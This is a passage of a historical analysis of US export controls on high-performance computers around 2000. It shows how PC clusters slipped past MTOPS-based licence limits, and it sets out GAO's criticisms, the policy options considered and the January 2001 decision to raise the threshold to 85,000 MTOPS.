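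The ban's wording created a deeper weakness for clusters. It covered items that would raise the CTP of an earlier computer, but exporters did not add up computers on a local network, so connecting a second computer to the first left the CTP of both unchanged. On a plain reading, a seller could knowingly supply a computer for a cluster without supplying a prohibited upgrade. The performance limit would not stop the sale, though other rules on weapons work might.

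The control list did cover circuit boards designed to be combined so that their joint CTP exceeded the limit, even if each board was shipped separately and rated below it. This rule suited the boards of a commercial parallel computer, which a buyer could otherwise have imported one at a time. However, it exempted boards designed for a product family whose largest version stayed within the limit, such as the main board of a PC.

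The list also covered equipment specially designed to link computers at more than 1.25 billion bytes per second. Fast Ethernet carried a hundredth of that rate and Gigabit Ethernet a tenth, and the entry excluded network access controllers anyway. A cluster builder could therefore buy the computers, the boards and the network without reaching any of these limits.

### Three computers of 24,000 MTOPS

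Suppose that in late 2000 a university in a tier 3 country ordered three of the four-processor computers the industry was expecting, each rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, below the licence level of 28,000. The table shows four ways to rate the purchase, using the formula as printed in 2001. The two middle rows assume links fast enough for k to equal 1.

| Treatment of the three computers | Calculation | Rating in MTOPS |
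|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 × 24,000 | 72,000 |
| Counted as one machine, one element per processor | 24,000 + 0.75 × 24,000 + 0.75 × 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Counted as one machine, eight elements per processor | 24,000 + 0.60 × 24,000 + 0.45 × 24,000 | 49,200 |
| Linked by a local area network | no addition | 24,000 each |

The two middle rows differ because the coefficients depend on the number of elements. With eight elements in each processor, the first computer fills places 1 to 32 in the list, the second starts at place 33 and the third at place 65. GAO did not give the number of elements in the chip, but its two figures imply several, so the formula's true result would have been lower than 60,000.

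Either way, a manufacturer would have needed a licence to sell the three computers as one machine joined by specially designed hardware, but nobody needed one when the university joined them with Ethernet. The number of computers the university bought made no difference, because each was still rated at 24,000.

Officials would still have known about the sale, because each computer was above the notification level of the time. The seller would have had to file a notice beforehand and report afterwards who had received the computer. Sales to China also needed an end-user certificate from the Chinese government. An official who read three notices for the same university might have asked why it wanted the computers, and if the official had objected, the seller would have needed a licence.

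Smaller computers left no such trail, so the most ordinary way to build a cluster was also the least visible to the government. According to GAO, the fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Twenty single-processor PCs at 3,500 MTOPS each add up to 70,000 on paper, but each PC is below the notification level, the licence level and the 6,500 MTOPS at which the general list began.

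The executive branch knew about clusters when it chose the 28,000 MTOPS level. In reports to Congress in February and August 2000, the President noted that foreign users could assemble fast systems from commercial workstations or personal computers. Yet officials based the level on single computers. They expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, and put the limit slightly above that. GAO objected that the reports left out the 70,000 MTOPS that clusters could reach, and argued that including it would have shown that the control system was ineffective.

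The example was also soon out of date. Even a single machine rated at 72,000 MTOPS needed no licence under the 85,000 MTOPS threshold published in the Federal Register (2001) that January.

### Why the plain sum is too high

The sum of 72,000 MTOPS, like the 70,000 figure for existing clusters, leaves out the time the computers spend distributing work and exchanging results. For this reason, GAO warned against multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of processors in a cluster.

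The formula's discounts are only a partial correction because they are the same for every program. Its result of 60,000 or 49,200 does not depend on whether the three computers hardly communicate or constantly exchange small messages.

CTP was also a rough measure of a single machine. In December 1997, government, industry and university specialists met to review it and found that the performance of delivered systems could differ from the rating by a factor of two because designs varied so widely. By 2000, the specialists GAO consulted considered the rating outdated. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out how long the processor waited for data from memory, how fast data moved inside the machine and how the parts were connected. Two processors with the same clock speed could therefore perform quite differently.

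These errors make exact comparisons between a cluster and the limit less reliable, but they do not show that the limit worked. The official rating of a single large computer was also a theoretical maximum, and real programs would have run below it. The three computers would have to lose more than 60 percent of their theoretical speed to fall below 28,000, and even then their real speed would be compared with another machine's theoretical speed. Some programs would lose that much on a slow network, but many would not.

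### Duties below the threshold

A computer below the licence level could still be controlled, because besides the performance rules, the regulations had others that applied according to the customer or the intended use.

The broadest of these concerned weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* reminded exporters that they needed a licence, even for a sale that would not otherwise require one, if they knew or had reason to know that the computer would be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons activities or missile delivery systems. The government could also impose the requirement by informing the exporter about a particular sale. Under the 1998 rule, the requirement still applied if the exporter had filed a notice and no agency had objected.

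Until October 2000, sellers also had to find out whether a tier 3 customer was military. After the separate military limit ended, a tier 3 army could buy a computer of 24,000 MTOPS on the same terms as a university, provided that the seller did not know it would be used for weapons of mass destruction or missiles.

End-use rules could in principle cover a cluster, since they did not depend on speed. If a missile laboratory told a seller what it wanted 50 PCs for, the seller needed a licence for all 50. But someone had to know the purpose, and buyers of ordinary PCs seldom had to explain theirs. Checking how a computer was used after export was difficult even for large machines. In November 1998 the Commerce Department reported that it had completed only one inspection of an exported fast computer in China since an agreement on such visits that June. Inspectors could confirm that a computer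 was at the right address but could not readily tell what it had been calculating.

The Entity List removed the need to discover the purpose of each sale. It named foreign organisations that the Commerce Department judged too likely to divert goods to weapons of mass destruction or missiles, and sellers needed a licence to supply them. GAO nevertheless found that one Indian computing centre on the list was advertising a new system built from clusters of workstations and commercially available network technology. GAO did not say where the centre had obtained the parts, but the case shows at least that being listed did not prevent an organisation from building a cluster. This is unsurprising, since the components were on sale throughout the world and an unlisted firm could buy them.

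Tier 4 countries faced the strictest rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *License Exception CTP*, a summary chart for exporters, stated that the exception was not available for these countries. The 6,500 MTOPS level, below which other countries could buy computers freely, did not apply to them either. A separate anti-terrorism entry in the control list began at 6 MTOPS, less than a two-hundredth of a Pentium III desktop's rating. Tier 4 was therefore the only group of countries for which American controls covered the ordinary PCs in a cluster regardless of the buyer.

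## Could clusters do the military work, and who built them?

By 2000, a buyer in a tier 3 country could assemble a cluster with a higher combined rating than any single computer that sellers could ship there without a licence. For much military work, the cluster could replace a controlled machine, although it used a smaller share of its theoretical speed and was harder to program. It was a poor substitute in a few tasks, especially some kinds of code-breaking. There is much less evidence about who built clusters in restricted countries. India had at least one, but American officials knew little about what such machines did.

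### How much the processors must exchange

Some problems, which computer scientists call "embarrassingly parallel", divide into almost independent parts. Trying every possible key to an encrypted message is one example. A 56-bit key, a common length at the time, has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values. A PC that tests an illustrative 2 million keys a second needs about 1,140 years to try them all, and 100 such PCs need about 11. Each PC receives a range of keys at the start and reports back only if it finds the right one, so even a slow office network is fast enough.

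Most simulations of physical events need more data exchange than this. Simulations of air flowing over a wing or a shell striking armour divide space into blocks that exchange border values, as weather forecasts do. Clusters run these simulations well if the blocks are large, but less well if the program changes the shape of the grid as it runs, because nodes with less work then have to wait for those with more.

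The hardest programs for a cluster are those in which any processor may need any piece of data at any moment. Suppose a program looks up random entries in a large table spread over 64 nodes. On average, 63 of every 64 look-ups need an entry stored on another node. Each of these requires a message out and a message back, which takes 200 microseconds if each message takes 100. If each node waits for an answer before making its next request, it makes about 5,000 look-ups a second, and the whole cluster makes about 325,000. A single computer that held the whole table in memory and took 0.2 microseconds per look-up would make 5 million. Programmers can recover some of the loss by packing many requests into one message, but only if the program can make those requests without waiting for earlier answers.

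Even a program that cannot be divided among nodes may suit a cluster if its user has to run it many times. Weapons scientists often repeat a simulation, changing one value each time, and compare the results with test data, according to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the House Select Committee's report on China. The committee was writing about fast computers in general, but each node of a cluster could run a copy of the program with a different value, as long as the whole problem fitted in that node's memory.

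### How military programs ran on mass-market processors

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's 1998 study sorted military applications into ten categories. *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements* (Games, 2001) gives a better idea of how such programs performed on cheaper hardware. Games asked whether computers built on mass-market microprocessors were adequate for national security work, or whether it still needed vector supercomputers such as the classic Crays, whose custom processors work through long lists of numbers very efficiently.

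Games, of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, interviewed users and programmers in ten areas of military and intelligence computing over two weeks in April 2001. He judged that mass-market processors were providing useful capability in all but codebreaking. He acknowledged that his survey was small and informal, and it left out the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. It covered large commercial machines with fast custom links as well as clusters, so a group of PCs on office Ethernet would often have done worse.

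He compared machines by processor utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak speed that a computer sustains on a real program. For n processors,

utilisation on n processors = utilisation on one processor × parallel efficiency,

where parallel efficiency is the speed-up divided by n. If a program runs at 10 percent of peak on one processor and has a parallel efficiency of 80 percent, the whole machine runs at 8 percent of peak.

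| Program | Vector supercomputer | Mass-market processors |
|---|---|---|
| Global weather model | 40–45% of peak | 10–15% |
| Radar images from U-2 spy planes | 50% | 16% at first, 29% on a later machine |
| Airflow on irregular, changing grids | 50% | 2–10% |
| Design of stealthy aircraft | 70–80% | 70–80% |

Most of the losses in the table come from the first factor in the formula. Mass-market processors could calculate faster than their memory could supply data, so they spent much of their time waiting, even when running alone. The House Select Committee similarly wrote in its technical afterword that a carefully tuned program might reach 80 to 90 percent of peak on a Cray, but that programs on parallel machines typically reached only 10 to 20 percent.

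These losses weaken the case for clusters less than they seem to. The single machines closest to the tier 3 licence level in 2000 were servers with four or eight mass-market processors, which also lost time waiting for memory. Compared with such a server, a cluster was further slowed mainly by its network. Compared with a vector supercomputer, it was slowed by both memory and network, but a buyer could make up for low utilisation by adding processors if the program divided well. In Games's illustration, 16 vector processors with a peak of 10 billion FLOP/s each, running at 50 percent of peak, sustain 80 billion FLOP/s, as do 800 ordinary processors with a peak of 1 billion FLOP/s each, running at 10 percent.

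Stealth design suited ordinary processors best. One common method turns the problem into a large, dense set of linear equations. Solving these is the same calculation as the Linpack test, and the processor does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches. The hardware still mattered, since Avalon, which used Fast Ethernet, had reached only about a third of its peak speed on Linpack.

Weather and ocean forecasting were harder. Programmers spent about three years converting the main American models to message passing and failed to convert one ocean wave model because its nested grids divided the work unevenly among the processors. But the converted weather models met the forecasters' deadlines, so Games counted the area as a success.

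Parallel efficiency in his survey was often as high as 80 percent, but usually because users had enlarged the problem as they added processors, which kept each processor's block large. Enlarging the problem helps a researcher who wants a more detailed simulation, but not an officer who needs the same answer sooner. One group's computers modelled the spread of chemical or biological agents within a 10-hour limit for planning, but Games concluded that the same models would not help during an actual attack.

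The House Select Committee noted that computers that travel with the forces may have to be customised because of limits on size, weight and power, which would rule out a room full of PCs. It also said that detecting targets quickly by radar generally required tightly coupled processors. Clusters suited command and communications networks much better, since separate computers could efficiently provide the power needed. Games likewise found that many programs used by a group studying foreign missiles needed only one processor or a loose network of workstations.

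The House committee wrote that networked workstations could provide significant capabilities in cryptology, but Games rated cryptanalysis the one serious failure for clusters. They were probably thinking of different tasks. Trying keys one after another divides perfectly among machines, as in the example above. Games was relying on a Defense Science Board task force, which reported in October 2000 that cryptanalysis needed very fast random access to a large shared memory, measured in billions of updates a second. Clusters perform worst on that kind of work.

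### What the count of 172 applications means

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer also listed individual military applications with the ratings of the computers that ran them. GAO counted 172 applications in the list that had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, the new tier 3 licence level. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 decision opened to tier 3 buyers. The President's report to Congress on that decision mentioned only 22 applications.

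The House committee published a similar count of Defense Department applications, which also covers faster machines.

| Rating of the computer, in MTOPS | Applications | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2,000 | 61 | 61 |
| 2,000 to 7,000 | 24 | 85 |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | 8 | 93 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 30 | 123 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 47 | 170 |
| Above 30,000 | 22 | 192 |

Nearly a third of these programs ran on machines below 2,000 MTOPS, the strictest tier 3 limit of 1996, so the performance limits had never kept anyone from running them. Many others ran on machines rated between 20,000 and 30,000 MTOPS, probably as much because American laboratories owned those computers as because the programs needed them. A Defense Department memorandum of August 1995 gave 21,000 MTOPS, the rating of a full 16-processor Cray C90, as the highest practical performance available to the department's research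 laboratories.

The 1998 study warned against reading the ratings as requirements. A program that had run on a machine of a given rating might run on a slower one, and might fail on a faster one with a different design. The House committee added that users could often accept less detail or a longer wait. The count therefore supports GAO's complaint that the President had told Congress too little, but it does not show how many of the 172 a cluster could run. That depends on how each program can be divided among the cluster's machines, which an MTOPS rating does not measure.

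Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of computing needs that depend on other resources, in this case test data. The House committee published estimates that a country with full test data needed only 200 to 400 MTOPS for simple and intermediate designs. A Pentium III desktop had at least three times that. With only some test data, an intermediate programme such as India's or Pakistan's needed 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, which a small server could provide. None of these countries needed a cluster to get past the licence level.

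Advanced and ageing weapons require far more computing, from 4,000 to 1 million MTOPS with some test data and more than 1 million with none. Without test data, scientists need to simulate the explosion in three dimensions, and the best clusters of 1999, at about 70,000 MTOPS, fell far short. Between these extremes, a cluster could give a state such as China more computing than it could buy in one unlicensed machine. However, the committee said it was unclear exactly how valuable computers rated between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS were for two-dimensional weapons modelling.

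### The Livermore analysis and the doubts

The strongest official case for taking clusters seriously came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In February 2000 its analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security", and that it made no sense to control single machines at levels below what clusters could reach. According to GAO's summary of their findings, clusters of readily available parts performed up to about a third as well as the best distributed-memory parallel computers (large machines whose processors exchange messages). Clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers themselves, and clusters were much easier to build than three years before.

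"Up to about a third" describes the best case, and GAO did not say which programs the analysts had used. In an earlier estimate, from August 1995, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the Defense Department, predicted that by 1996 users could link computers with a combined rating of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS. After six months to a year of programming, the cluster would perform about as well as a single 20,000-MTOPS machine on a particular problem or a narrow set of problems, which is between a quarter and a half of its combined rating.

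If that ratio still held in 2000, clusters rated at 70,000 MTOPS would have matched single machines of roughly 17,500 to 35,000. The tier 3 licence level of 28,000 lies within that range, so existing clusters could replace a machine that needed a licence on favourable programs but not on others. The gap is therefore much narrower than in a direct comparison of 70,000 with 28,000. The evidence for the ratio is weak, however. The estimate came from a series of specialist meetings, and the institute told GAO that it had kept no documentation of them.

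Experts who met in October 1997 to discuss how to measure computers for export control were more sceptical. They came from computer manufacturers, including Intel, IBM and Silicon Graphics, and from government bodies, including the National Security Agency and Livermore. Most agreed that a large collection of ordinary processors on an external network was fundamentally different from a parallel machine that one manufacturer had designed and supplied with software. Some problems would run well on networked workstations, others would need a major redesign of the software, and for many, no redesign would let a network compete with a suitable fast computer.

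They also argued that a hostile state would need several years to write the software for a large network, by which time the best computers elsewhere would be about ten times faster. But a weapons laboratory does not have to keep up if slower computers are enough for its task. The Institute for Defense Analyses had concluded that someone short of computing power would run the program for longer or in less detail.

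Jeff Hollingsworth, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the House Select Committee that converting a program to message passing could be quite easy or very difficult, depending on how its data could be divided. He thought graduate students and some undergraduates could convert a single program. The committee could not establish whether any commercial software was both ready for message passing and useful for defence science.

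It concluded that nobody had yet shown how much time and what resources it would take to adapt and run significant defence programs on linked systems. It also noted that the United States was researching linked systems to model its own nuclear weapons in three dimensions.

Los Alamos staff, who had built some of the best-known clusters, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. They said people in countries such as China and India knew how to build them, and that the laboratory was in contact with some who were solving the same kinds of technical problems. But a production computing centre also has to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data among the computer, its disks, the network and long-term storage. Manufacturers supply software for this with their large machines. Without it, staff have to do this work by hand.

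Avalon needed only four part-time caretakers, but they served about ten regular users rather than a whole weapons programme. The Livermore analysts accepted the point about labour but thought it mattered less in India and China, where skilled workers were plentiful and cheap. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's summary of the 1998 study, large computers had also been controllable partly because their users depended on the manufacturer's support. A country willing to do the support work itself escaped this form of control.

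GAO's other advisers thought that clusters would be unsuited to some tasks. Members of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee and a Defense Department official pointed to problems that programmers could not break into parallel parts, and to battlefield tasks that needed rapid answers. If such tasks mattered militarily, requiring licences for large single machines could still be effective. The President's August 2000 report also said that a few applications still needed traditional computers, but it did not name them.

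### American laboratories change over

A 1995 US Defense Department memorandum found that workstations, whether networked or clustered, were not replacing fast computers, and that massively parallel machines had limited use in most defence research because the software did not exist. By 2001, when Games did his interviews, the department and other agencies had spent about five years and a great deal of money rewriting programs for mass-market processors. Machines using these processors were so popular that researchers complained mainly about the queues.

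Games found that because of the conversion, scientists were spending their time on programming instead of research. He thought weather forecasting was the clearest example. European forecasters, who had access to Japanese vector supercomputers, could predict a typhoon's path three days ahead about as accurately as Americans could two days ahead.

True clusters came slightly later than commercial parallel machines. The Army Research Laboratory was the first of the Defense Department's main computing centres to try them, according to R&D World's *Translating Great Power into Great Productivity*. In 2000 it set up a test system with a 16-node Alpha cluster and an eight-node Intel system. It added a 256-processor Linux cluster in 2003 and bought three more clusters in 2004. The largest had 2,048 Intel processors and ranked 13th in the world that year. The doubt the House committee recorded in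 1999 therefore lasted only a few years, at least for a rich country with experienced programmers.

### India

The best-documented cluster in a restricted country is one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre, which GAO pictured in its report. GAO did not say when the cluster was built, how many processors it had, how fast it was or what it was used for. The photograph shows that an Indian research institute had a cluster by 2000, but it is not evidence of weapons work.

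The Indian computing centre on the Entity List has a closer connection to weapons, but GAO cited only the centre's advertisement for a clustered system and did not report any test of what it advertised. GAO also identified Indian organisations on the list that used fast computers for military purposes, but did not say whether those computers were clusters. The President's reports of 2000 did not mention India.

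India's best-known home-built supercomputers are the PARAM series, which the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing launched in 1991. PARAM 10000, announced in 1998, linked servers with Sun processors, and its makers claimed a peak of about 100 billion FLOP/s. That would have been about two-thirds of the enlarged Avalon's peak, though a maker's peak figure is a poor guide to how fast real programs ran.

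### China

China had ample parts for building clusters. The House Select Committee estimated that Chinese buyers acquired about 4.5 million desktop computers, portables, small servers and workstations in 1998, and that government, industry and educational institutions used 90 percent of them. Chinese companies made about 60 percent of the machines from imported parts. Network equipment was also available. One supplier of fast cluster networks listed China and India among the 17 foreign countries where it had installations.

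The committee named no Chinese cluster of ordinary PCs. The closest machine it described was Galaxy III, which China unveiled in 1997 and which used Western microprocessors. The committee rated it at 10,000 MTOPS in one place but wrote elsewhere only that it "may" reach that speed. Galaxy III shows that Chinese engineers could combine imported chips into a machine above the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers. The committee also found that Chinese application software lagged further behind the rest of the world than Chinese hardware did.

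Buying complete machines was the better-documented route. The committee calculated that China might have received 603 American computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more since 1996, about 77 percent of them rated below 4,000. It judged that China had been using fast computers for nuclear weapons work but conceded that information about China's military use of them was limited.

A single large machine was easier to police than a cluster because it could be traced in a way that a few dozen ordinary PCs could not. In December 1996, for example, a dealer in Hong Kong sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a scientific institute in China, and it ended up in Changsha. The Chinese trade ministry later said that the real buyer was a company with military ties and that the institute in Changsha did not exist. After American officials made enquiries, Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

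### Russia and Iran

The documented Russian cases also involve purchases. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws by selling fast computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. At the time of the House committee's report, investigators were also looking into Silicon Graphics' sale to a second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70.

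Russia had the expertise to use such machines. Ivan Sofronov, who co-wrote *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a study of the technology's controllability, was head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16. But Russia lacked a competitive computer industry. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) cited a joint American and Russian study from 1991, which found that Russian manufacturers had not yet matched Intel's 386 processor. A Russian cluster would therefore have needed imported processors, but these were ordinary goods by the late 1990s.

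Because the tier 4 rules covered even desktop PCs, anyone building a cluster in Iran would have had to get American machines through other countries or buy non-American ones. GAO gave no example of a cluster in Iran or Russia, but this is weak evidence that none existed, since PC sales generated no notices and American agencies were not looking systematically.

### What Washington did not know

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer tried to find out which countries could productively use fast computers for which military purposes. They called this a critical question that they had been "unable to pursue satisfactorily". They asked the American national security agencies and received few answers. They concluded that the government did not appear to be gathering such intelligence systematically, and that it knew less about individual foreign organisations than the export controls required.

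In his reports of 2000, the President told Congress that there was little danger of most tier 2 and tier 3 countries diverting fast computers to useful military work. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had based this statement on the 1998 study, whose authors had said they could not make that assessment.

The study also warned that other countries might work differently from the United States or find methods that needed less computing. American laboratories had decades of programs written for vector supercomputers, and converting them took years. A foreign laboratory that began with a cluster could write its programs for message passing from the start.

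## What did governments consider and do about clusters?

American officials never found a workable way to control clusters. In 2000 GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the computer controls, but few of them would have affected a buyer who linked ordinary PCs. In January 2001 the White House concluded that limits on computer hardware no longer worked, though the law required it to keep one. Over the next five years the government raised the limit again and replaced the formula behind it, but the new formula still left out computers linked by an ordinary network.

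### GAO's report and the agencies' reply

Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, requested GAO's December 2000 report. Over ten months, GAO staff interviewed officials at four departments, the CIA, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, and four large computer manufacturers. They concluded that controls on individual machines could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled computers into a faster system.

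Officials had known of the problem for years. A classified government study predicted in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century. A year later, the Stanford study *Building on the Basics* found that clustering was helping to make fast computers uncontrollable.

The 1997 law required the President, when he raised the thresholds, to report to Congress on how easily other countries could get computers of the new speed, all the military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found his reports of February and August 2000 inadequate on all three points. They described clusters in general terms but omitted the fact that existing clusters already exceeded the new thresholds. They covered only three of the ten categories of military use in the 1998 Stanford study. Officials at the responsible Defense Department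 agency told GAO that they had relied on that study because they lacked the resources for their own review, but they chose the three categories themselves. The reports also did not assess how any particular use would affect national security. The Defense Department replied that the military uses of fast computers were "almost ubiquitous" and that the reports had given examples. GAO answered that the law required the reports to cover all military uses.

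GAO recommended that the Commerce Department, with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, convene a panel of experts to compare the costs, benefits and feasibility of other ways to protect national security. It also wanted the Defense Department to decide how to counter any military gains that other countries made with American computers, including those sold without a licence. The Defense Department already had to report to Congress each year on transfers of sensitive technology, but it did not have to include unlicensed computers, the kind used to build clusters.

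The Energy Department supported the panel. The Commerce and Defense Departments largely accepted GAO's findings on clusters but rejected its remedies. Commerce called a panel counterproductive and unnecessary because the agencies and experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, were already reviewing the matter. The Defense Department said that it too was consulting experts. GAO asked both departments for documents but received none showing the kind of review it had proposed. It found only a narrow search for a better way to rate single machines, and it noted that the CSIS group's task was to design an international agreement on sensitive exports. GAO then suggested that Congress make both recommendations mandatory.

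### Twelve options and one buyer

Neither GAO nor anyone else had tested whether any of GAO's twelve options would work. Applying them to one case shows how much each could have done about clusters. Suppose a research institute in a tier 3 country buys twenty single-processor PCs rated at 3,500 MTOPS each, connects them with an ordinary Ethernet switch and downloads free cluster software. The ratings add up to 70,000 MTOPS, and the institute does not tell the sellers what the PCs are for.

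| Option | What officials would check | Effect on this buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting processors | Number of processors in each computer | None |
| Power dissipation | Watts per MTOPS, relative to the size of the case | None |
| Common benchmark | Each computer's score on a test program | None |
| Indexing to sales | Whether the processor is in mass production | None |
| Indexing to the TOP500 | Whether the computer is fast enough for the list | None |
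| Attainable performance | Rating with every processor slot filled | None |
| Memory bandwidth | How fast data moves between memory and processor | None |
| Thresholds at cluster level | Each computer's MTOPS, against a higher limit | None |
| Military countermeasures | What other countries could do with the computers | None |
| Interconnect controls | Network switches and cards | May need a licence for the switch |
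| Software controls | Programs the buyer wants to run | May lose some programs |
| Tagging and monitoring | Signals from a device on each computer | Officials might notice the cluster |

### Better ways to rate one computer

Most of the options would have changed how officials rated a computer at the time of sale. At that point the institute has twenty separate PCs, which become one fast system only when it connects them.

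A rule based on the number of processors would have been simple. It might, for example, have required a licence for any computer with eight or more, and it would not have had to change each time a faster chip appeared. But the Commerce Department's technical advisers told GAO that specialists did not agree on what counted as one processor, and that unusual designs would need exceptions. The rule could also have produced odd results, such as requiring a licence for a server with eight of the same 3,500 MTOPS processors but not for the twenty PCs.

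The advisers briefly considered power dissipation but rejected it. The measure depends on the size of the case, so two equally fast computers could have received different ratings.

A common benchmark looks more promising for clusters because Linpack, the test the advisers considered, can measure a whole cluster at once, as it did with Avalon. However, no one can test a cluster until it is built, and an exporter needs a figure before the sale. The score also depends on software, and the advisers warned that an exporter may not know which operating system the customer will use. Computer companies added that designers could build machines to suit whatever test the government chose.

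Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, proposed tying the limit to sales. Every six months the Commerce Department would decide which American processors had entered mass production, and require licences only for computers that exceeded some multiple of one such processor's speed. A new computer would become exportable after, for example, 100 or 500 commercial sales in the United States. One official told GAO that the approach was flawed because it was not based on national security. It would also have lifted export controls on the very parts people use to build clusters.

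Other experts suggested controlling any computer fast enough for the TOP500 list, or for its top 250 or 100 places. The list is public, and the speed needed to enter it does not jump whenever one or two new chips appear. No single PC would have come close to any of these thresholds. The rule might also have loosened as clusters joined the list and raised the speed needed for each place.

Rating a computer by its attainable performance, as if every processor slot were full, would have closed the upgrade loophole. But it would not have changed the rating of a PC with a single slot. GAO reported the criticism that buyers could still link their computers after delivery without the U.S. government knowing.

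The memory bandwidth option was meant to keep controls on traditional supercomputers while leaving clusters, such as the twenty PCs, alone. The director of the Defense Department's programme for modernising its fast computers described a rule based on how quickly data moved between the processor and main memory, possibly combined with the number of processors. It would have separated mass-market computers from traditional supercomputers such as those from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu. Industry experts estimated that manufacturers sold about 300 of these supercomputers a year. Department officials wanted to keep them from countries of concern because the machines could solve military problems that programmers could not divide among the nodes of a cluster.

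### Controlling the links, the programs or the use

Only three options would have interfered with the institute's plans, and each had a serious weakness.

Restricting the network equipment that joins separate computers into a cluster could have worked only if all of it came from the United States or from countries bound to enforce the same rules, but manufacturers around the world already made it. Industry representatives told GAO that governments could control only some products at the top of the market, where the technology was proprietary and customers depended on the manufacturer's support. A ban on the best networks would still have hurt programs that need constant communication between computers, but the institute would have kept its Ethernet switch and run its other programs.

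Software controls would not have prevented a country from linking PCs, since Linux and other cluster software were free on the internet. The Defense Department was beginning to study ways to protect military programs instead, such as making a program run on only one type of machine or destroy itself if someone tampered with it. Some commercial programs already needed a key that the supplier issued each year. Most officials and industry representatives whom GAO interviewed thought that security classification, export rules or trade secrecy already protected any program that could be protected. Protecting programs would have most affected a country with plenty of hardware and little software of its own, which is roughly how the House Select Committee had described China, but it would not have affected a laboratory that wrote its own programs.

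Tagging meant fitting an exported computer with a device that would report to the United States. The customer would have to cooperate and could tamper with the device unobserved. Laboratory and Energy Department officials doubted the government had the resources to monitor so many computers, and said monitoring could not reveal what a computer was calculating. They also expected privacy worries to drive away legitimate customers. To catch clusters, the government would have had to tag ordinary PCs, and Chinese buyers alone acquired millions of them a year.

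According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, the House committee had proposed in 1999 that Congress require tests of computers intended for export if buyers might use them in clusters. Buyers could use almost any PC with a network card in a cluster, so it is unclear what the tests could have ruled out.

### Accepting clusters

The remaining two options were based on the premise that clusters could not be controlled. Livermore's analysts wanted to raise the limit on single machines to the effective speed of clusters built from readily available parts, which they put at 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS, and to revise it as processors and networks improved. Under that limit, the institute could have bought its twenty PCs as before, or a single computer of similar rating, without a licence. Livermore thought this would at least make the government acknowledge its real exposure. Critics doubted that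 officials could set such a limit consistently, because a cluster's effective speed depends on its network and the programs it runs.

Military countermeasures would have moved the problem out of export policy, with the Defense Department assuming that other countries had the computing power and planning its forces accordingly. The Commerce Department preferred a simpler approach and considered the best countermeasure to be keeping leading technology available to the American military and its suppliers. GAO observed that neither department had explained whether or how anyone had worked out which threats to counter.

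### The January 2001 decision

On 10 January 2001, 23 days after GAO's report, the outgoing Clinton administration announced that it would raise the tier 3 level from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. The White House fact sheet, *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), also covered the administration's review of alternative controls, a review that began in autumn 1999.

The administration had concluded that "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" could cope with changes in technology and the market, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. It also acknowledged that the United States could do little to stop other countries from obtaining computing power by networking machines. Its other main argument, according to Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, was that processors were becoming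 faster so quickly that the restrictions were obsolete. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), Deputy Defense Secretary Rudy DeLeon called hardware controls "no longer effective" and pointed to controls on software instead.

But the administration did not add any software to the control list. The next day, the cluster builder Lindahl (2001) pointed out on the Beowulf mailing list that Scyld Beowulf, a cluster software package, was still uncontrolled even though Iraq could use it to build a machine above the limit. He doubted that controlling it would have achieved much, because a medium-sized cluster took little effort to build.

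McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that the White House set a new limit because the 1997 law still required one, whether or not hardware controls worked. They add that President Clinton urged the next administration to seek the law's repeal.

Officials had also changed how they chose the number. For earlier increases, they had asked manufacturers which processors they would be selling in about six months and calculated the rating of computers that used them. For the new limit, the Defense Department estimated the performance that tier 3 countries could achieve by clustering computers by the end of 2001. Stephen Lord of GAO described this method at a Senate hearing on 15 March, published as *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, and said GAO had not examined the department's assumptions closely. In effect, the government had adopted Livermore's option of raising the limit to the level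 of clusters, but it had used a forecast of that level.

### The hearing and the end of early notice

Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing, objected to the forecast. He said the fastest known clusters of mass-market parts were still at about 70,000 MTOPS, so the government was lifting controls on single machines that were faster than any such cluster. Jeffrey Phillips of GAO agreed, but added that some clusters were faster because they used proprietary or export-controlled parts.

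Susan Westin, who led the GAO team, took no position on whether 85,000 was the right level. She complained that the President had again not analysed the military uses that the new level allowed. Phillips gave examples of work that had run on computers rated at about that level, including ocean modelling, data processing on board drones and submarine simulations.

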